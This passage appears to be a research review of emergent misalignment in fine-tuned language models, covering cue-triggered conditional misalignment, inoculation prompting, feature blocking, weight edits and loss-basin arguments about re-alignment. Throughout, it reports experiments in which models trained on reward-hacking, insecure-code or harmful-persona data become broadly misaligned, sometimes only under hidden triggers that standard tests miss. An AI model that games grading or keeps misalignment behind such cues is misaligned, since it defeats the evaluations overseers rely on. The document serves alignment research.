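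In one experiment, the bad data were examples of an assistant gaming the grading criteria of low-stakes tasks, under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean data were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant instruction. After training, Qwen3-8B answered open-ended questions from the original emergent misalignment work. Under the grading instruction, its misalignment rate was 6.7% after training on bad data alone, about the same as before training, and 15.7% after training on a dataset of the same size that was only 20% bad. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near its original level in both cases.

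Clarke and colleagues found a larger effect with a harmless trait. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer requests from a user called Michael with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. Only 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael then took on a 19th-century persona. When they added training examples in which other users received current bird names, the share rose to 71.9%, while answers to users with other names rarely changed. They also found the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which has no personas, so it seems to be a general feature of learning from contrasts.

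Their explanation uses ridge regression, which fits a line to data while penalising large coefficients. It chooses a to minimise

Σ (y − a · x)² + k(a₁² + a₂²),

where y is the strength of the trait in an example and k sets the size of the penalty. Let the first number in x now stand for the training task, such as naming birds, and the second for the cue. Every bad example contains both, so the data can't show which of them goes with the trait, and the penalty decides. Clarke and colleagues argue that it favours the task.

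Suppose the task is more prominent than the cue, so that a bad example is x = (3, 1), and the trait has strength 0.8. With a very small penalty, the solution is close to a = (0.24, 0.08), since 3 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.8. A general question that contains the cue but not the task is x = (0, 1), which produces a shift of only 0.08, so the trait is hardly visible.

Clean examples of the same task, without the cue, have x = (3, 0) and a trait strength of zero. Fitting them pushes the first coefficient towards zero, so the second has to rise to about 0.8 to fit the bad examples. The same general question now shifts by 0.8, ten times as much as before, although the bad examples haven't changed.

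Clarke and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, but it fits several of their other results. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the bad data in task and format, and unrelated instruction data did not produce it. In an experiment where the trait was answering in German, the effect vanished when they removed the cue from the bad examples. Extra training steps on the bad data alone did not reproduce the effect.

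But benign data isn't always necessary. In one run with enough bad examples, Gemma 3 4B learned to answer in German without any benign data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* trained models from three families only on harmful examples that contained triggers, and misalignment still dropped from its baseline of 9.5–23.5%. This suggests that a meaningful trigger may be enough to confine misalignment.

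For re-alignment, these results suggest that benign data should contain the same cues as the bad data. A benign example with both the task and the cue is evidence that neither goes with the trait, whereas one with only the task makes the cue a more likely explanation for the trait. But Clarke and colleagues mixed the benign data with the bad, and benign training that comes afterwards may work differently. Dubiński and colleagues re-aligned their models only with general data. A direct test would be to re-align one copy of a misaligned model with secure code and another with chat, then ask both the standard questions with the coding instruction.

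### Inoculation prompting and its leftovers

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the bad answers. During training, developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In one example from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a model is trained on code that hard-codes solutions to pass the tests, with an instruction to write such code. In four settings, they found that this method reduced how much of the unwanted behaviour the models learned, with little loss of the wanted skill.

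The method can be selective. In a toy experiment from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

The persona selection model explains this in the same way that it explains why the educational code data seemed harmless. Giving a bad answer is little evidence of a bad character when someone asked for that answer.

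But an instruction that appears in every bad example is also a cue. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that a model can learn to show a trait only when a fixed pattern is present, and that this can look like successful inoculation. Rephrasing the instruction often made inoculation much less effective at suppressing unwanted traits, as we would expect if part of the benefit came from the exact wording. That part seems to be much larger in some experiments than in others.

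Dubiński and colleagues found leftover misalignment of this kind in several settings. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without an instruction, the inoculated models looked aligned on the eight questions. When a new instruction described the model as "a maximally truth-seeking AI", misaligned answers returned. The same instruction did not produce misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

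Training on the educational data had a similar effect. The resulting GPT-4.1 models had a misalignment rate near zero on the plain questions, but 7.1% when the questions included a classroom framing and a note that the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4o's rate with this framing was only 0.3%, so Betley and colleagues' conclusion about the educational data holds much better for GPT-4o, the model they based it on.

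The cues that bring a hidden persona back can be hard to guess. In another experiment, models were trained on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked to use that format, they gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training brought this close to zero in most runs, but using the instruction again in testing raised it to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

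Not all of this is due to inoculation. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered the persona in some inoculated models, but it also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models that were never inoculated. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated with a different instruction about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might have, only that instruction and others with nearly the same meaning brought the persona back.

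Less misalignment remains after inoculation when the model itself wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on deliberately wrong trivia answers. With the inoculation instruction in place, the misalignment rate on the eight questions was 21.6% if another model had written the trivia answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. After training on GPT-4.1's own answers, instructions similar or opposite to the inoculation instruction triggered no misalignment.

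Written reasoning may also help. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on answers that another model wrote without reasoning, the rate under the inoculation instruction was 18.4%. It was 3.1% when the other model reasoned before answering and the training data included that reasoning. With the reasoning removed from the data, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on DeepSeek seeing the reasoning.

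These two factors might explain why inoculation works well in practice. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in their reinforcement learning runs, where models learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude. But the tests that measured this reduction did not include the inoculation instruction, so the result is only weak evidence of how the models behave when a similar instruction appears.

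A developer could also apply the instruction to only some of the data. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* points out that ordinary inoculation doesn't specify which traits should depend on the instruction. If every training answer is helpful, in French and in capitals, a model might come to need the instruction to write in French as well as to write in capitals. Selective inoculation is meant to preserve the wanted traits and narrow the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted ones.

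### Blocking the persona's features

If the misaligned persona depends on a few internal features, developers could try to keep those features from growing during fine-tuning. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They selected the features by steering, much as Wang and colleagues had.

They then added a penalty to the training loss. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

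λ × max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the latent's activation in the model being trained, z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength. If z₀ is 0.2 and z rises to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09λ. If z falls to 0.1, there is no penalty. Latents that fall with misalignment have the reverse penalty.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found latents using bad financial advice, and penalising those latents also reduced emergent misalignment from other bad datasets. Averaged over six subjects, a strong penalty reduced it by 93% on questions they had not used to select the latents, while the share of incoherent answers rose by less than 3 percentage points. The models gave bad advice on their training subject only about 4% less often than without the penalty. So a model can learn the narrow behaviour without most of the broad misalignment, whereas Nadaf's deletion during training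 prevented both.

But misalignment came back with prolonged training on the bad data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that other latents or layers had begun to play the same role, and changes to the method restored only part of the protection. The return shows that the selected latents were only one route to misalignment, so a developer can't treat their inactivity as proof that a model is aligned. It doesn't show that a fully formed persona had been hidden in the model, because the bad data was present throughout training.

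### Editing the weights and testing for a return

Editing the weights after training has been even less successful. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf tried three edits on misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, and none removed the tendency towards misalignment.

Nadaf then tested whether the edits had removed the tendency or only suppressed it, by measuring how easily it returned. In the clearest case, misalignment reappeared at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the activation pattern that carries it had re-formed inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. Other weights could evidently rebuild the pattern, which agrees with his finding that an adapter can produce the persona even when its weight changes are all prevented from writing it directly.

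Qwen2.5-14B became misaligned under a strong enough push before it had seen any bad data, so misalignment that returns under pressure doesn't necessarily mean that something survived the repair. The test can therefore show whether the misaligned persona was removed only if it is also run on the original model. If the repaired model needs as strong a push as the original did, the repair has probably worked, at least for that kind of push.

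Repeated training is the closest thing to such a test for benign data. If re-alignment only suppressed the misaligned persona, a second round of bad data should bring it back more easily than the first round produced it. The existing cycling experiments don't settle this. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, bad data became less effective, perhaps through loss of plasticity. Rao and colleagues' re-aligned model could become misaligned again with length-matched data, but that could happen whether the persona had been removed or suppressed. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to compare how many bad examples it takes to misalign a re-aligned model with how many it takes for a model that has had the same amount of benign training but no earlier bad data.

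## What the evidence says about basins in weight space

Quick recovery of the default persona suggests that it lies at the bottom of a valley in weight space. In this picture, bad data pushes the model partway up the side, and a little benign data lets it roll back down. This is the fourth claim in the persona-shift explanation.

The picture is misleading in one respect. A ball on a hillside rolls because gravity always acts on it, but a model's weights stay where they are once training stops, however many conversations the model has afterwards. They move again only if someone trains the model on new data. In the simplest method, each step changes the weights θ by

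θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the loss on that data, ∇L lists how fast the loss rises with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Changing the data changes L, and with it the whole landscape. The weights a model reaches after training on insecure code may lie at the bottom of a valley for the insecure-code loss and on a steep slope for the secure-code loss.

### Three meanings of "basin"

In research on training, a basin is usually a region around a minimum of some loss, from which training on that loss leads to the minimum. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)², with a single weight θ, has minima at −1 and 1. Training in small steps leads from 0.1 to 1 and from −0.1 to −1, so the two basins meet at 0. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) calls a basin wide if the loss rises slowly in most directions, and deep if the minimum is much lower than its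 surroundings.

Other researchers use "basin" for a region in which a model's test scores stay the same when random noise disturbs its weights. "Stable region" is a clearer name, because the definition doesn't imply that training leads there.

A conversation could also have a basin, meaning that the model returns to its usual persona after a user pushes it into another. Like the drift in Lu and colleagues' Llama model, this return would change the activations and the text but not the weights.

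The fourth claim combines the first two meanings, and evidence that a region is stable is not evidence that training leads back to it.

### Loss barriers

One way to test whether two settings of the weights share a basin is to measure the loss on the straight line between them. *BUMP* (2026) gives a definition of the loss barrier that it credits to Frankle and colleagues (2020):

barrier = max L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)),

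where the maximum is over all λ from 0 to 1. Suppose the losses at the two ends are 1.0 and 1.2, and the highest loss on the line between them is 1.9. The barrier is 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8, so the line crosses a ridge.

This definition works only when the two ends have similar losses, and an original model and its misaligned version do not have similar losses on the bad data. If the loss rose steadily from 1.0 to 2.0 with no ridge, the formula would still give a barrier of 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by subtracting, at each point on the line, the loss that a steady change from one end to the other would give. The steady rise then has a barrier of zero.

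Models with a shared history normally have a low loss barrier between them. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that a low-loss straight line can connect models that branched from the same early checkpoint. The original, misaligned and re-aligned versions of a model branch later, after all of pretraining and post-training. Models can also behave very differently without a high barrier between them. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that mixing the weights of an "Instruct" model and a "Thinking" model along a straight line produces working models.

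A high barrier would be informative, but it wouldn't prove that training can't get from one model to the other, because training can follow a curved path around it.

### From quick recovery to a basin

The argument from quick recovery to a basin needs four premises:

1. After bad fine-tuning, a little benign data quickly restores normal behaviour.
2. If the behaviour is normal again, the default persona has returned.
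3. If the default persona has returned, the weights are back near where they started.
4. If the way back was short, the original weights lie in a deep or wide basin.

GPT-4o's results on the standard questions support the first premise well, but differences in answer length and the effect of ordinary chat complicate the results in other models. The second premise is doubtful because of conditional misalignment, and because GPT-4o's toxic persona latent stayed above its baseline after re-alignment.

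The third premise is false as a general rule, since many different weights can produce the same behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf found eight weight directions that three published misaligned models shared. He then fine-tuned the model on bad data again while preventing any change along those directions. The misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, so other weight changes could evidently produce much the same behaviour. Presumably, many different weight changes could restore good behaviour too.

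Depth and width should affect recovery speed differently, contrary to the fourth premise. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is often close to ½kθ², where k is the curvature and θ is the distance from the minimum. Each training step then multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηk, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, covering nine-tenths of the way back takes 22 steps if k = 1 and two if k = 7. A wide basin has low curvature, so it should make recovery slower over the same distance. Fast recovery is therefore better evidence of a steep slope or a short distance than of a wide basin.

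A model can recover its default persona quickly even if nothing is special about that persona. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss is θ² on benign data and (θ − 1)² on bad data. Training on bad data moves θ from 0 to 1, and training on benign data moves it back at the same rate. Each loss has a single basin that contains both points, with no barrier between them. Someone who watched only the benign training would see a rapid recovery and might wrongly conclude that 0 was a natural resting place.

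Quick recovery supports the basin claim only if recovery is easier than the original misalignment, given comparable data and training. Existing results don't establish this. Safety-trained models can lose their good behaviour very easily, according to earlier work described in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Five passes over ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, and one pass over the harmless Alpaca dataset raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. These rates are for harmful requests, so they measure lost refusals rather than emergent misalignment. If misalignment is as easy to cause as to reverse, two nearby regions with no barrier between them explain quick recovery as well as a basin does.

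### Stable regions and cliffs

Chen, Wei and colleagues (a different team from the one that introduced persona vectors) provide the most direct evidence of stable regions. They added random noise to all the weights of three open chat models and retested them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

In Qwen2.5-7B, noise with a typical size of 0.001 per weight left the safety score at a perfect 1.0, and the mathematics and knowledge scores didn't change up to 0.0015. Coding was more fragile, scoring 0.88 without noise, 0.45 at a noise level of 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger models had larger stable regions. The 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5's region was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's, and the half-billion-weight version had almost none.

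To compare these regions with ordinary fine-tuning, Chen, Wei and colleagues needed a distance. Noise of size σ in each of d weights moves a model by about σ√d. For 7 billion weights and σ = 0.003, this is

0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251.

They use this as the radius of the stable region for Qwen2.5-7B and compare it with that model's distances from several related models.

| Model compared with Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
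|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| After fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| After fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Its own base version, before post-training | 25.98 |
| Its official long-context version | 152.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a separately pretrained model | 1,820.83 |

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the stable region. Their full list doesn't quite support this, because it includes a distance of 359 between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned.

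The base version lies at a distance of only 26 from the chat model, about a tenth of the radius, yet it has no default assistant persona. Chen, Wei and colleagues left base models out of their tests because these models can't hold a conversation. A model can therefore be well within the radius and still behave very differently, because the radius applies to random directions and post-training doesn't move the weights in a random direction.

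They demonstrate the same point by searching for the direction that does the most damage. In that direction, all the scores collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. In a space with billions of dimensions, a region can be stable in nearly every direction and still have some in which a small step ruins performance. Random noise would almost never move the weights in one of those directions, but training on harmful data moves them towards whatever makes harmful answers more likely. In their AdvBench run, the model quickly learned to open with agreement and its refusals collapsed, while its mathematics, coding and knowledge scores held up.

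The flat floor of the stable region also depends on how Chen, Wei and colleagues measured performance. They scored each answer as either right or wrong, or either safe or unsafe. If the model always chooses its most probable answer, the probability of a refusal can fall from 95% to 55% without changing the score, but a further fall to 45% reverses it. When they plotted a measure based on likelihood instead, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. They argue that the stable region is not just an effect of this threshold, because noise often changed the wording of a refusal without turning it into compliance. This is reasonable evidence that the behaviour is robust.

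A region where the test score is constant can explain why small changes to the weights do no harm, but its flatness would not reverse a large change. Training follows the slope of the likelihood loss, and the test score has no slope in such a region.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also prove a limit on how much damage fine-tuning can do. If p is a model's average score under noise of size σ, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D, then

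score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where the score afterwards is also an average under noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.61 at a distance of 0.003 and only 0.02 at a distance of 0.01. Even the AdvBench run moved the weights seven times further than that. The guarantee is valid, but far too weak to protect a persona from realistic fine-tuning.

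It may be possible to make stable regions larger. The team pretrained a small GPT-2 model with noise added to its weights and compared it with a normally trained one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the noise-trained model's loss on text like its pretraining data from 2.97 to 3.37, and the normal model's from 2.94 to 3.49. A wider region was therefore associated with less forgetting, though only in a model with 127 million weights and little or no persona.

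### Following the insecure-code gradient

In one experiment on emergent misalignment, Chen, Wei and colleagues computed the gradients of the insecure-code and secure-code losses in Qwen2.5-7B, then moved the weights in a straight line along each. Knowledge scores held up about equally well in both directions, but the AdvBench safety score held up over a much shorter distance in the insecure direction. They conclude that insecure code moves a model out of its safety region but not out of its capability region, and that this explains emergent misalignment.

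The first half of that conclusion fits the measurements, but the explanation doesn't follow from them. AdvBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which the original insecure-code model mostly still did, and neither benchmark tests for harmful answers to harmless questions. Training also recomputes the gradient at every step, so its direction can change after the first one. In Nadaf's experiments, a first step on ordinary chat favoured misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did, which is a good reason not to infer much from an initial gradient.

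### Curvature along persona directions

Nadaf measured how the loss changes around the original model along the eight weight directions that the three misaligned models shared. Moving a small distance t from a minimum raises the loss by roughly c|t|ᵖ. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum has p = 2. If p were 4, the bottom would be much flatter, and a move of 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.0001c instead of 0.01c. Such flatness could explain why fine-tuning changes the persona so easily, since the weights could move far before the loss rose much.

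Nadaf found no such direction. The exponent was 2.001 along the persona directions and 2.002 along random ones, and the method correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial case with a flat bottom. One would expect an exponent of 2 at almost any smooth minimum, so it isn't evidence of a special basin either.

The eight persona directions were steeper than random ones. Their total curvature was 6.92 times that of a matched random set, and most of it was in a few of the eight. Moving the weights along these directions therefore changes the model's behaviour unusually fast. By the earlier arithmetic, training on a loss that penalises the change could also reverse it fast. Such steepness is nearly the opposite of a wide basin, but it may help explain quick recovery.

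The steepness may simply reflect how Nadaf built these directions. He used the weight changes of models that had already learned to behave differently, and such changes would tend to lie along directions that affect behaviour, unlike most random directions. Directions built from benign fine-tuning might be just as steep, and Nadaf lists this among the comparisons he did not run. Curvature at the original weights is also a local measurement, so it can't show whether there is a ridge farther along the way to the misaligned model.

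### Whether different solutions occupy separate basins

The best precedent for linking basins to behaviour comes from older and much smaller models. Juneja and colleagues studied copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of a new output layer.

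The copies did well on ordinary test sentences but had learned different strategies. Some relied on shared words, so they tended to classify "the dog was scared by the cat" as following from "the dog scared the cat". Others used word order and grammar. Along the straight line between the weights of two models, the loss on ordinary test sentences rose sharply if their strategies differed but not much if they shared one.

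A barrier measured only from the two ends of a line can miss a ridge if the loss falls and then rises along the way. Suppose the losses along a line are 1.0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0. No point is higher than the ends, so the barrier is zero, but a ridge of height 0.5 separates the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore sorted the models into clusters using the largest barrier between any two points on the line, which they call the convexity gap. A model's cluster predicted its strategy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

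The researchers also tracked models during training on a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning. Models near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted towards the larger one, while models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it. Models should behave this way if the clusters are basins, and the result shows that fine-tuning from a shared starting point *can* end in separate basins of the same loss.

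The comparable question for emergent misalignment is whether a model can fit the same bad data in two ways, one narrow and one broad, with a ridge of higher loss between them. Training with an added penalty can find a narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for one without using a penalty. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. In some runs the learning rate fell smoothly, and in others it repeatedly rose again, which can move a model from one minimum to another.

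They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large gap in alignment would suggest that the better run had found a different kind of solution. The largest gap shrank as they tested the models on more questions, so much of the apparent difference was noise. In most of their experiments, a lower training loss went with more misalignment.

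Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues conclude that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or may have reached several minima that all produce emergent misalignment. Their caution is justified because they compared the finished models' scores, which can't distinguish these possibilities. Measuring the loss between the runs' final weights, as Juneja and colleagues did, would help tell them apart.

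### A sudden transition

If a model crossed a ridge during fine-tuning, it might change abruptly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported such a change in their small misaligned models, where the adapter's direction turned suddenly during training. Rao and colleagues looked for the same signs in Qwen2.5-14B while alternating its fine-tuning data between risky and safe financial advice.

To measure turning, they compared the adapter's position v at step t with its positions five steps earlier and later:

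cosine between (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ).

A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) turns through a right angle, so it gives 0.

With a rank-1 adapter, they found a sudden turn near step 200 in the first round of risky advice, but none in the following round of safe advice or the second risky round. In their original runs, however, behaviour changed most abruptly at the start of the safe round, when misalignment fell. A turn in the adapter is therefore an unreliable sign that the persona is changing.

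The size of the gradient wasn't a clearer signal. In the runs with a rank-32 adapter, Rao and colleagues saw no distinct spike within a round, apart from one near step 200 that they consider spurious. The gradient did spike whenever they switched between the risky and safe datasets, in either direction. This is roughly what we would expect if neither region were one the model tends to settle in, because each switch puts the model on a slope of the new loss.

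Gradients were also smaller overall during the safe round. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model may resist misalignment and return from it more easily. The basin claim depends on that asymmetry, but the smaller gradients could have other causes. The safe answers in their original dataset were much longer than the risky ones, and averaging the loss over more tokens can make gradients smaller and steadier whatever the answers contain. The safe answers may also have been closer to the model's usual style, and so easier to predict.

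A sudden change in behaviour wouldn't prove there was a ridge. The misalignment rate counts answers that fall below a fixed score, so it can jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Bad traits also don't always appear together. *Emergent Misalignment: Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training* tested Qwen2.5-7B at every checkpoint of a medical fine-tuning run, and false statements became common before malicious ones. If the model had crossed from one persona's basin into another's, it should have acquired both traits at about the same time.

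### Reverting towards pretraining

Some models seem to return to an earlier state more easily than they left it, but that state may not be the assistant persona. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are "elastic" and tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama models and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (the backward direction) and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (the forward direction). The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The gap ranged from substantial (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two directions use different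 text. If early checkpoints write more predictable answers, the backward loss will be lower even without any pull towards pretraining.

Their other main experiment is closer to re-alignment. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. Ji and colleagues call the rapid fall "rebound". Rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

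They explain this with an analogy to two springs joined end to end. The same force F stretches both, so

F = k₁ × Δl₁ = k₂ × Δl₂,

and the stiffer spring stretches less. The size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a small amount of new training would disturb the aligned behaviour about 1,000 times as much as the pretrained behaviour. The mathematics assumes that the model fits all the datasets jointly, whereas real models learn from them one after another, so the exact ratio shouldn't be taken literally.

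Ji and colleagues always produced the reversion with further fine-tuning, so their results aren't evidence that weights move back by themselves. The results also count against the usual valley picture, because if any behaviour has a strong pull, it is the pretrained model's, and that model can produce villains as well as assistants.

Ji and colleagues' theory can still explain the recovery of a misaligned model if it is applied to post-training and the narrow fine-tuning that follows. Post-training usually involves far more data than 6,000 bad examples, so almost any further training should disturb the bad behaviour more than the assistant's. This would fit Epifano's finding that training on ordinary chat removed about half of the added misalignment. The explanation depends on how much data supports each behaviour and doesn't require a barrier or a minimum at the original weights. Ji and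 colleagues did not test it on emergent misalignment.

### Making a good persona harder to leave

OpenAI has some evidence that training can make a good persona more persistent. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Their model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users than a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning.

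One experiment tested persistence in conversation by instructing an ordinary model and a specially trained model to act as a bad medical adviser. Averaged over five health and mental health tests, the ordinary model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the specially trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to be a careful medical adviser helped both models about equally, so the special training made the model harder to push towards harm without making it less responsive in general. This is only partial evidence for a basin in the conversational sense, because the experiment measured how far the models moved under pressure but not whether they returned afterwards.

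The fine-tuning experiment is more directly relevant to weights. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models on bad medical advice and measured how far the models' scores fell.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
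| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The specially trained model learned to give worse medical advice, though somewhat less thoroughly, and it did not develop most of the broad misalignment. If a basin around the good persona means that the persona is hard to dislodge with bad data, this is the most encouraging result so far.

But the comparison model in this experiment had no reinforcement learning, unlike the one in the conversation tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. They describe the result as early evidence that personas can be "more or less deeply entrenched". The extra training might also have given the model a separate habit of behaving well outside medicine, which the medical data never contradicted. That would explain the entrenchment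 without relying on the geometry of weight space. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't re-align the two models afterwards, so it is unknown whether the more entrenched persona would have returned faster.

### Measuring the whole path

Each of these experiments covers part of the route. Chen, Wei and colleagues followed one gradient away from the original weights, Nadaf measured curvature close to them, and Rao and colleagues tracked turns along the way. Nadaf also cites Arturi and colleagues (2025), who found that different narrow tasks change overlapping sets of weight directions. This overlap makes misaligned models more likely to end up in similar places, but it doesn't determine whether a ridge surrounds those places.

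A fuller test would compare the original weights θ₀, the misaligned weights θ₁ and the re-aligned weights θ₂. The simplest measurement is the distance from θ₀ to θ₂ as a fraction of the distance from θ₀ to θ₁. In the toy model with two weights, fine-tuning changed the weights by (0.03, −0.04), a distance of 0.05. Suppose benign training then changes them by (−0.03, 0.02). The weights end up (0, −0.02) from where they began, so two-fifths of the original distance remains, regardless of how the model answers. If this fraction were typically large for re-aligned models, the third premise would be false.

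Researchers could then measure losses and misalignment rates along the three lines that join these points. They should include losses on the bad data, the benign data and general text, because a ridge in one loss may be absent from another. For instance, a ridge between θ₀ and θ₁ in the general-text loss would suggest that the two personas occupy separate basins of that loss.

Testing whether further training tends to lead back to θ₀ requires a different experiment. Researchers could set the weights halfway between θ₀ and θ₁ and train from there on text that favours neither persona, such as encyclopedia articles. If the weights usually drifted towards θ₀, and did so from the halfway points to several different misaligned models, the original weights would have a pull independent of the data's content. Epifano's use of ordinary chat comes closest to this experiment, though such chat isn't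 neutral between the two personas.
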